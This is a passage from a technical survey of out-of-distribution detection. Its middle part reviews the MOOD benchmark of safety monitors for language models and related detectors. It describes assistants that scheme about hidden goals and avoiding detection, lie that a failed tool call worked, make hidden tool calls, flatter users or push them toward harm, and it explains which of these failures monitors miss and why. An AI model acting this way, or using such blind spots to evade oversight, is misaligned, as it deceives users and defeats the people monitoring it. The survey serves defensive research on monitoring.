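| Example outliers and the ability to retrain | Outlier exposure | Collecting outliers and further training |
| Budget for several networks | Ensemble disagreement | Training and running every network |

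Krumpl and colleagues consider the top methods on established benchmarks a reasonable choice for a classifier trained in the standard way. They recommend nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance or GRAM for a classifier trained with newer techniques or strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The alternative is to test several scores on the classifier itself.

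Outlier exposure makes most sense when developers can predict which kinds of unfamiliar input are likely. A factory that sorts food, for example, can photograph stones, plastic and packaging in advance. It might still add a nearest-neighbour score to detect objects that nobody thought to photograph. An ensemble is easier to justify when the developer wants the extra networks anyway, for instance to improve accuracy, or when mistakes are serious enough to warrant running several networks on each input.

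When computing time is short, a system could compute energy for every input, which adds almost nothing to a network's running time, and search for nearest neighbours only when the energy is fairly high. Most inputs would then skip the slower search, but the system would miss unfamiliar inputs that have low energy. In the two-class example, network A would give the input at 6 a very low energy, so the system would never run the search that could have shown it was unfamiliar.

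## Detecting unfamiliar conversations with language models

A developer who builds an image classifier usually has its training photographs and can measure how far a new photograph lies from them. A large language model has no such obvious reference point. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from much of the internet. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and ratings to teach it how to respond to users. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that the training data is often proprietary, that text outside it is hard to find because it is so broad, and that several phases of training make it unclear which data defines the training distribution. Even a developer with full access would struggle to use the data, because calculating statistics over a whole corpus takes too much computation and a sample may misrepresent something so varied (Liu, Pourreza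 and colleagues, 2026, *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*).

A safeguard's own training data is a more useful reference point than the training data of the language model underneath it. Suppose a safety classifier, or guard model, was trained only on English examples. The underlying language model may have been trained on plenty of Swahili text, but the guard model has had no examples of harmful conversations in Swahili, so it has to extrapolate. The guard model's developers have its training examples, and the set is small enough that they can measure how far a new conversation is from it.

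### A benchmark that leaves failures out

Existing guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because their vast safety training datasets may already cover any failure a researcher can collect. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on deliberately limited data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), appeared in May 2026.

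To make the main training set, Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model write responses with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model scored the actual harm, and they used the scores to divide the 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe ones. Monitors could use only this set, 533,620 general examples of instruction following, and a pretrained model. The researchers then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from this data.

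| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has worded to get past its training | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a software tool exists, or that a failed call to one succeeded | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for and doesn't mention it | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
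| Scheming | Reasons about a hidden harmful goal and about avoiding detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and puts the user's beliefs ahead of the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 1,499 |

In the first four sets, the prompts themselves are unusual. In the last three, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are new.

To check that the failures were missing from the guard model's training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each failure's defining property in samples of the test conversations and the training data. It found the property in at least 92.8% of the test conversations. It found five of the properties in at most 1.4% of the training conversations, jailbreaks in 2.9% and controlling in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the language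 model. If some were real, controlling was less novel than the other failures, which might partly explain why it was the easiest to catch.

### Five signals and one threshold

The benchmark compares five monitoring signals. The first is the score from an ordinary guard model, which is higher when a conversation is more likely to be unsafe. The second is the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models.

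The third is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ to each of $T$ tokens, given the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Feng and colleagues trained a separate language model on only the safe conversations, so its perplexity should be higher on conversations unlike the safe ones.

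The fourth signal is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of the safe training conversations. The fifth comes from a model trained only to follow instructions. The model rates from 0 to 100 how well the conversation complies with a set of written rules, then estimates how certain it is in response to a separate prompt.

A monitor can combine the guard model's score with a novelty score in a weighted sum:

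$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

Suppose the monitor adds $\lambda$ times a conversation's Mahalanobis distance to its guard score, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1, and flags every total above 4. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 55 totals 1.5 and passes. A harmful conversation of a familiar kind, with a guard score of 3 and the same distance, totals 8.5 and is flagged. A strange conversation with a safe guard score of −4 but a distance of 95 totals 5.5, so it is flagged too.

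Feng and colleagues used the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, because tuning it on the seven new failures would have defeated the purpose of the test. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22.

### What the monitors caught

The table gives the recall of monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

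| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Guard ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
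| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, including the familiar kinds of harm. When those rows are excluded, the guard model catches less than a third of the unsafe conversations, and adding both novelty scores raises its recall by about 8 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy.

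Allowing more false alarms has a similar effect. With a threshold that flags 2% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone has an average recall of 44.1% over all eight sets, close to the 44.8% that it achieves with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. The benefit of the novelty scores also depends on the threshold. At 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raises average recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%, but at 2% it raises it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (In this comparison, the figure for Mahalanobis distance at 1% is 43.1%, slightly below the main result.)

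The instruction-tuned model did much worse than the guard model, with its compliance score averaging 18.2% recall. It sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme. On the other five language models in the study, the compliance score caught nothing. That can happen if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, because no threshold can then separate them from the unsafe ones. Even so, the instruction-tuned model had the best result on hidden tool calls, 14.7%, and adding its stated uncertainty to the guard model's score raised average recall to 41.2%.

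### Why some failures went unnoticed

In one test conversation, a user asks for a music playlist. The assistant calls the right tool and gets an error message, then tells the user that the playlist is ready. Almost every token is typical of such a conversation, and only the mismatch between the error and the cheerful reply is wrong. Perplexity can miss this mismatch because it averages over the whole text.

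Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If five of the tokens have a probability of 1/1000 instead, the perplexity rises only to 4.6. If 100 of them have a probability of 1/20, it rises to 8.9. Sycophantic replies resemble the last case because flattery affects many of their tokens. This fits the results, in which perplexity helped more than Mahalanobis distance on sycophancy but was useless on tool calls.

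Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so a distance score added little to what the guard model already detected. Insecure code and tool calls lay further away and had the largest relative gains, but those gains were small in absolute terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, whereas recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

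Recall also depended on which model the activations came from. On Gemma 2 9B, the guard model's activations at the last token gave an average recall of 44.8%, and the pretrained model's gave 39.4%. The guard model makes its decision from the last token, the only one whose activations can draw on the entire conversation. Its activations gave higher recall even though they may have lost distinctions that did not matter in training, which Feng and colleagues suspect is why many new failures look familiar in their plot.

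The ensemble failed because its members' scores were highly correlated, as can also happen with reward models. All five members started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same conversations. Using the highest score helps only if the members' scores differ more on new failures than on safe conversations. Otherwise, the threshold rises along with the scores. With Qwen2.5 7B, the ensemble did slightly better than a single guard model, at 33.5% against 32.0%.

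### Larger models and more varied training data

Larger guard models generally caught more. The table gives the average recall over all eight sets for two families of language models.

| Language model | Guard model | Guard + both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
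| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

In the Qwen family, the smallest model with both novelty scores did slightly better than a guard model about 20 times its size. The perplexity score needs a second language model, but two small models still take far less compute than one large one. In the Gemma family, the 2B model with both scores did worse than the 27B guard model alone, and the scores added almost nothing at 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. It is hard to predict how much novelty scores would help much larger models, because there are only three sizes in each family and one family breaks the pattern.

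A developer could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure, so that a new failure is more likely to resemble something in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven sets to the training data. Some of the sets resemble each other, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

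To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity, they compared two arrangements. In the first, six guard models each learned from a different additional set, and a failure of the seventh kind counted as caught if any of them flagged it. In the second, a single guard model learned from all six sets. Both arrangements benefit if one of the six sets resembles the seventh, so if the single model does better, learning from varied failures together must have helped.

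| Failure left out of training | Caught by any of six models | Caught by one model trained on all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single model did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same or worse on most of the rest. Results on scheming improved with all six language models in the study. Results on hidden tool calls improved with all three Gemma models but not with the two larger Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

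The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. The single model's average recall on the seven failures is 51.8%, well above the 39.2% of the original guard model with both novelty scores. Part of this advantage comes from having seen similar sets, which a developer cannot count on for the next failure. But where a developer can collect more kinds of failure, these results suggest doing that first and using a novelty score for what remains, though insecure code would still get past almost every time.

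### The cost in false alarms

A threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations may flag a larger share of unfamiliar safe ones. To measure that share, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Average recall, all eight sets | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
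| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili more often than any kind of harmful conversation in the benchmark. With perplexity, recall was less than 2 points lower, and the monitor raised about a ninth as many of these false alarms. Perplexity would be the better choice for a service with users in many languages, unless its developers could first add samples of each language.

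Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance removed most of the false alarms and left average recall unchanged. So few examples can have a large effect because the distance depends on how much the data varies in each direction. Suppose 40,000 conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction of activation space, and Swahili conversations lie 10 from the average. They are then 100 standard deviations away. Adding 20 of them raises the standard deviation to about 0.24, which reduces their distance to about 41 standard deviations.

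The repair requires someone to notice the false alarms, confirm that the conversations are harmless and add samples of them. Swahili is an easy case because it is one well-defined kind of novelty. A monitor in real use would encounter many kinds, and each could cause false alarms until someone dealt with it. Once a language counts as familiar, the monitor also depends on the guard model to detect harm in that language, so developers should test the guard model's ability to do so separately.

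### Learning only from safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses no guard model. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe text and treats anything unusual as a possible threat. Three existing models each turn a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and T3 compares these embeddings with those of about 40,000 safe reference prompts.

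T3 computes four measures for each of the three models. For the first two, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that extends to that prompt's $k$-th nearest reference prompt, then checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, then checks whether this ball contains any reference prompts, and what share of them. This gives 12 numbers per prompt. A statistical model learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts, and unusual combinations get a higher novelty score.

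The table gives the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The results are for the version of T3 built on a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples. The first three tests contain offensive comments, and the other four contain harmful requests or jailbreaks.

| Test | T3 | Best competing method |
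|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction over the best competitor on OffensEval, but they compare T3 with a guard model that flagged 75.2%. The reduction is about 26-fold against Perspective API, the best competitor in their results. On the harder tests in the lower half of the table, a detector set to catch 95% of harmful prompts flags so many safe ones that few services could use it. T3 also did well on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its better version flagged 22.2% of them, although the guard model Llama Guard flagged only 14.8%. For this test, T3 learned from 3,500 prompts of the same kind.

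These tests are easier than MOOD because the safe and harmful texts come from different collections. A detector can separate a request to an assistant from an online comment by topic and style alone, whether or not the comment is offensive. The tests do not measure how often T3 would flag harmless online comments.

T3's results across languages have the same gap. On one collection of toxic prompts, its AUROC was between 97.7% and 98.2% in all 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a similar trace in every language. But they compared the harmful prompts in each language with a single set of safe prompts, so a detector that flagged everything in Polish would do very well on the Polish test. In MOOD, Mahalanobis distance did flag almost everything in Swahili. T3 needs a test on harmless prompts in each language before anyone can rely on its results across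 languages.

Two of T3's four measures depend on which other prompts are under test. In four tests, the detector flagged 21% to 35% of safe texts without these two measures and less than 4% with only these two. Harmful prompts from one collection tend to be close together, so the balls around them may be small and contain no safe prompts. A single harmful prompt among ordinary requests might have quite different neighbours, so T3 might do worse than in these tests.

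When safe and harmful texts were similar, every method performed at about chance level, with an AUROC of about 50%. Ganguly and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the collection that supplied MOOD's prompts, treating the response that people preferred as safe and the other as harmful. The two responses in a pair could differ by a single word, and some of the preferred ones contained profanity. This agrees with MOOD's results on tool calls, where most of each conversation also looked normal. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 to screen out clear outliers and a model that can reason about intent for borderline cases.

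The method is fast enough to check text while a model is writing it, so a system can stop a response partway through. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and had it check the text about every 20 tokens. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

### Keeping single tokens from disappearing in an average

Averaging can hide unusual tokens in activations as well as in perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in novel ones. Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so a Mahalanobis distance between averages cannot separate them.

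Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a direction $w$ and gives each token $z_s$ the weight

$$\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_r}}$$

If $w$ is (1, 1) and $\beta$ is 1, the first token of a familiar text gets 98% of the weight. The weighted average is then about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with $w$ is 1.93. In a novel text, both tokens get equal weight, so the average stays at (0, 0) and the product is 0. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two products, about 3.7. The full method sums these squared differences over many learned directions. With $\beta = 0$ and enough directions, the score equals the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

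AP-OOD needs only familiar texts for training but can also use examples of novel ones. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarises BBC news articles, with articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as novel inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts passed. On average, 39.7% of novel texts passed with ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 27.8% with the best earlier method and 4.7% with AP-OOD. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which most resemble the training data, the share fell from 92.2% with Mahalanobis distance to 12.9% with AP-OOD.

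The method helped much less on English-to-French translation. Using the activations for the translated text, it still let through 70.4% of novel texts, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. It let through 94.2% of one collection of news sentences. Perplexity was more competitive here than in summarisation, and Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable outputs. Because an article has many good summaries, a model may be uncertain which words to use even when the article is familiar. Uncertainty is a better sign of a strange input in translation, where there are fewer good outputs.

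These results support MOOD's explanation of why perplexity missed deceptive tool calls, and AP-OOD's weighting is a plausible remedy. But AP-OOD's tests are easier than MOOD's. A Reddit post differs from a news article throughout, whereas a false claim about a tool may take up one sentence. The threshold in AP-OOD's tests also flags 5% of familiar texts, while MOOD allows only 1%. The tests therefore don't show whether AP-OOD would catch the playlist lie.

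### Treating false answers as a novelty problem

A classifier given an unknown object still picks one of its known classes, much as a language model may make up an answer to a question it cannot answer. Liu and colleagues use this similarity to detect hallucinations, which they define as incorrect responses. They treat each token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes, and adapt two novelty scores from image classifiers.

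One score measures how closely the activations point in the direction of the chosen token's weights. The other measures how far the activations would have to move before the model preferred a different token. If $\hat c$ is the model's top choice, $c$ an alternative and $z$ the activations, this distance is at least

$$\frac{\big|(w_{\hat c} - w_c) \cdot z + b_{\hat c} - b_c\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

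If the top token's logit is 3 higher than the alternative's, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, the distance is 1.5. The method divides this by the distance from $z$ to the average training activation, then averages over alternatives and over the tokens of the response. A lower result suggests a hallucination.

Since nobody can compute the average over a language model's training data, Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits are as equal as possible, which they can calculate from the last layer's weights. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The direction score had an AUROC of 66.1% with the calculated point and 62.8% with an average taken from the dataset's training questions. The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but it supports their warning that a limited sample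 can be a poor substitute for the full training data.

The distance score had an AUROC of 69.2% when it used the 1,000 most likely alternatives and 68.2% when it used the whole vocabulary, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. Both scores are easy to add because they require only one response and no further training. But even with an AUROC of 69.2%, a correct answer looks less certain than an incorrect one about three times in ten.

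Like MOOD and AP-OOD, this work found that activations can reveal more than perplexity. But the test questions are not unusual inputs, so the scores mainly detect uncertainty about the answer, as MSP does in image classifiers. A language model that has learned a common misconception may choose it by a wide margin, and the distance score would then rate the false answer as reliable.

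## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

To turn a novelty score into a detector, developers must choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. They can do this using familiar data alone. They set aside familiar inputs that weren't used to train the model or fit the score, and decide what share of such inputs they can flag. If a service handles a million conversations a day and its staff can review 10,000, that share can't exceed 1%. The threshold is then the score that 1% of the held-out inputs exceed. Finally, the developers measure recall on kinds of novelty that they never used for tuning.

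The familiar inputs used to set the threshold must be ones the detector was not trained on. A training example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0, so a nearest-neighbour threshold set on training examples would be too low and would flag far too many ordinary inputs. Statisticians call the general approach Neyman–Pearson, which means fixing one error rate and then making the other as low as possible. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (2023) applies this approach to image classifiers.

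Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets, so that the outliers used for tuning differ from those in the final test. The final test should also include many kinds of novelty. In MOOD, the benchmark of unfamiliar conversations, 583 jailbreaks were enough to measure the guard model's recall on them to within about 4 percentage points. But its recall ranged from 0% on insecure code to 82.7% on controlling replies, so even a precise measurement of recall on one kind of failure is a poor guide to recall on another.

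### What conformal p-values guarantee

A threshold set on a sample is only an estimate. About 22 of 2,160 safe conversations lay above the threshold in MOOD, and with a sample of that size the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. Conformal p-values allow for this sampling error. The developer computes novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for $n$ held-out familiar inputs, called the calibration set. For a new input with score $s$, the p-value is

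$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags an input if its p-value $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate the developer is willing to accept. Suppose 4 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input. The new input's p-value is then 5/1000, or 0.5%, so a detector with $\alpha = 1\%$ flags it.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The detector flags the input only if its score ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 1%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any score and any distribution, even with a small calibration set. However, a detector with $\alpha = 1\%$ needs at least 99 calibration inputs to flag anything, because the lowest possible p-value with $n$ calibration inputs is $1/(n+1)$.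 With 50 inputs, that is 1/51, or about 2%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar inputs, and only on average. If 5% of familiar conversations are about medicine, a detector that flags 15% of those and 0.26% of the rest still has an overall false positive rate of 1%. A developer with enough medical conversations could use a separate calibration set for them.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs but doesn't cover recall, the share of novel inputs the detector catches. A detector that scored every input at random would meet a 1% limit on false alarms and catch only 1% of novel inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms on harmless novel inputs, because those inputs don't come from the calibration distribution. It no longer holds if the mix of familiar inputs changes after calibration.

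### How many alarms are true

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful and novel, 20,000 are harmless but novel, and the rest are harmless and familiar. In MOOD, the guard model with both novelty scores had an average recall of 45.7%, and it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations and 97.8% of harmless novel ones. At those rates, it would raise about 29,400 alarms, of which 46 would be true. The guard model alone had a recall of 38.8% and flagged no harmless novel conversations, so it would raise about 9,800 alarms, of which 39 would be true.

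The table shows the same calculation for other monitors from MOOD. The second row assumes that the guard model still flags no harmless novel conversations at the looser threshold.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Total alarms | Alarms per harmful conversation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 1% false positives | 39 | 9,800 | 250 |
| Guard model, 2% false positives | 44 | 19,600 | 450 |
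| Guard + perplexity | 43 | 12,000 | 280 |
| Guard + both novelty scores | 46 | 29,400 | 640 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 samples of the novel kind | 45 | 11,400 | 250 |

Adding both novelty scores to the guard model catches 7 more harmful conversations but raises 19,600 more alarms, or about 2,800 for each extra conversation caught. Adding perplexity alone raises about 500 alarms for each extra conversation caught. If reviewers had time for 20,000 alarms, the developers could instead loosen the guard model's threshold and catch nearly as many harmful conversations as with both scores.

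The 97.8% comes from an extreme test in which every harmless novel conversation was a machine translation into Swahili. Novel conversations in real use would probably be less strange on average, and the monitor would flag fewer of them. The recall figures are higher than they would be for new kinds of harm alone, because they include familiar kinds. On the seven new kinds, the guard model would catch 31 of the 100 harmful conversations, and adding both scores would raise this to 39.

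Better recall would barely reduce the proportion of false alarms. Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would raise 98 false alarms for each true one if it flagged 1% of familiar conversations and no harmless novel ones. At a recall of 46%, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 22,000 harmless conversations for half its alarms to be true. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 22,000 calibration conversations.

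### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no service could afford. These three invented detectors all have an AUROC of 92%.

| How novel inputs score | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 84% score above every familiar input, and the rest score like familiar inputs | 84% |
| All scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart | 37% |
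| Every novel input scores above 92% of familiar inputs and below the other 8% | 0% |

A service that can review 1% of its inputs would get no benefit from the last detector, although AUROC ranks it equal to the others. Developers should therefore compare detectors by their recall at the false positive rate they intend to use. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* criticises the usual measures for giving little weight to the threshold and proposes one that accounts for it. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) argues that each existing measure is incomplete on its own and that they are inconsistent when used together, and derives new measures from the best possible rule for rejecting inputs.

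The bell-curve example also shows why novel inputs are harder to detect when they are close to the training data. In the next table, the distance between the average scores of familiar and novel inputs varies.

| Distance, in standard deviations | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

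A stricter threshold reduces recall only slightly when the distributions of familiar and novel inputs are far apart. When they are close, a threshold that passes nearly all familiar inputs also passes most novel ones. A detector that does well at flagging photographs shown to a handwritten-digit classifier may therefore miss letters, which look more like digits.

### When no algorithm can learn to detect novelty

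More training data won't always solve this problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied algorithms that see only familiar examples and must choose a detector from a given family. They call detection learnable if, as the algorithm sees more examples, its error approaches the lowest that any detector in the family could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in a given collection.

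They proved that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair. The difficulty is overlap, where the same input could be familiar or novel. Suppose 10% of familiar digits are a plain vertical stroke (the number 1), and so are 4% of novel letters. If 1% of inputs are letters, almost every stroke is a digit, and the detector should accept strokes. If 90% are letters, strokes that are letters make up 3.6% of all inputs and strokes that are digits only 1%, so the detector should flag them. The training data contains only digits and looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from it whether to accept or flag strokes.

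Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection can fail for families of limited complexity, which are normally learnable in ordinary classification. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

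The results are more encouraging when developers know that their familiar data comes from one of a limited number of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single detector in the family can be nearly the best on both familiar inputs and every possible kind of novel input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) later extended the theory to commonly used evaluation measures.

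Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the negative results and found conditions that restore guarantees. They proved that even if the distributions of familiar and novel inputs do not overlap and the algorithm may choose any detector, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every such pair of distributions, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are novel. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

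They also distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a uniform guarantee, developers know in advance how many examples are enough for any distribution in the collection. Under a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm always stops with an accurate detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution and has no fixed limit. All the conditions in the table assume that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap.

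| Further condition | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates familiar from novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
| The density of familiar or of novel inputs is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
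| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region and have a continuous distribution | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Under the gap condition, every novel input is more than $\tau$ from every familiar one. A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of $\tau$ accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest, so it never accepts a novel input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

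For a convex region, the detector accepts every point that lies between training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle. Straight lines between training examples touch the edge only at those examples, so the detector rejects familiar inputs elsewhere on the edge. A continuous distribution rules out this case because it assigns zero probability to the edge.

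Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that these conditions may explain why detectors work on benchmarks despite the impossibility results. But developers rarely know how wide the gap is, and the required number of examples can be enormous. Dividing a square into cells a tenth as wide takes 100 cells, while dividing a ten-dimensional cube the same way takes ten billion. Kalai and Kanade's abstention guarantee avoids the impossibility results differently, because their algorithm is also given the unlabelled inputs it has to classify.

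### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores themselves don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence scores reflect the model's uncertainty about which known class fits, and distance scores reflect how unusual the activations are.

One network, trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so their activations almost entirely overlapped. Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs, because some are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly receive several labels. Confidence scores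 separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average.

To find out how much information the activations contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel activations, which a real detector could not do. Even for the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on novel images that resemble ImageNet's. Irrelevant activations also caused some of the error. For four smaller models, restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one kind of novel image made detection worse on others, so developers would have to know in advance which kind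 the model would encounter.

Li and colleagues argue that the common remedies don't solve the problem:

- Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, although novel inputs remain just as possible. In one of their experiments, detection got worse with more data.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only on inputs that resemble its examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that learned from cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" could recognise bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.
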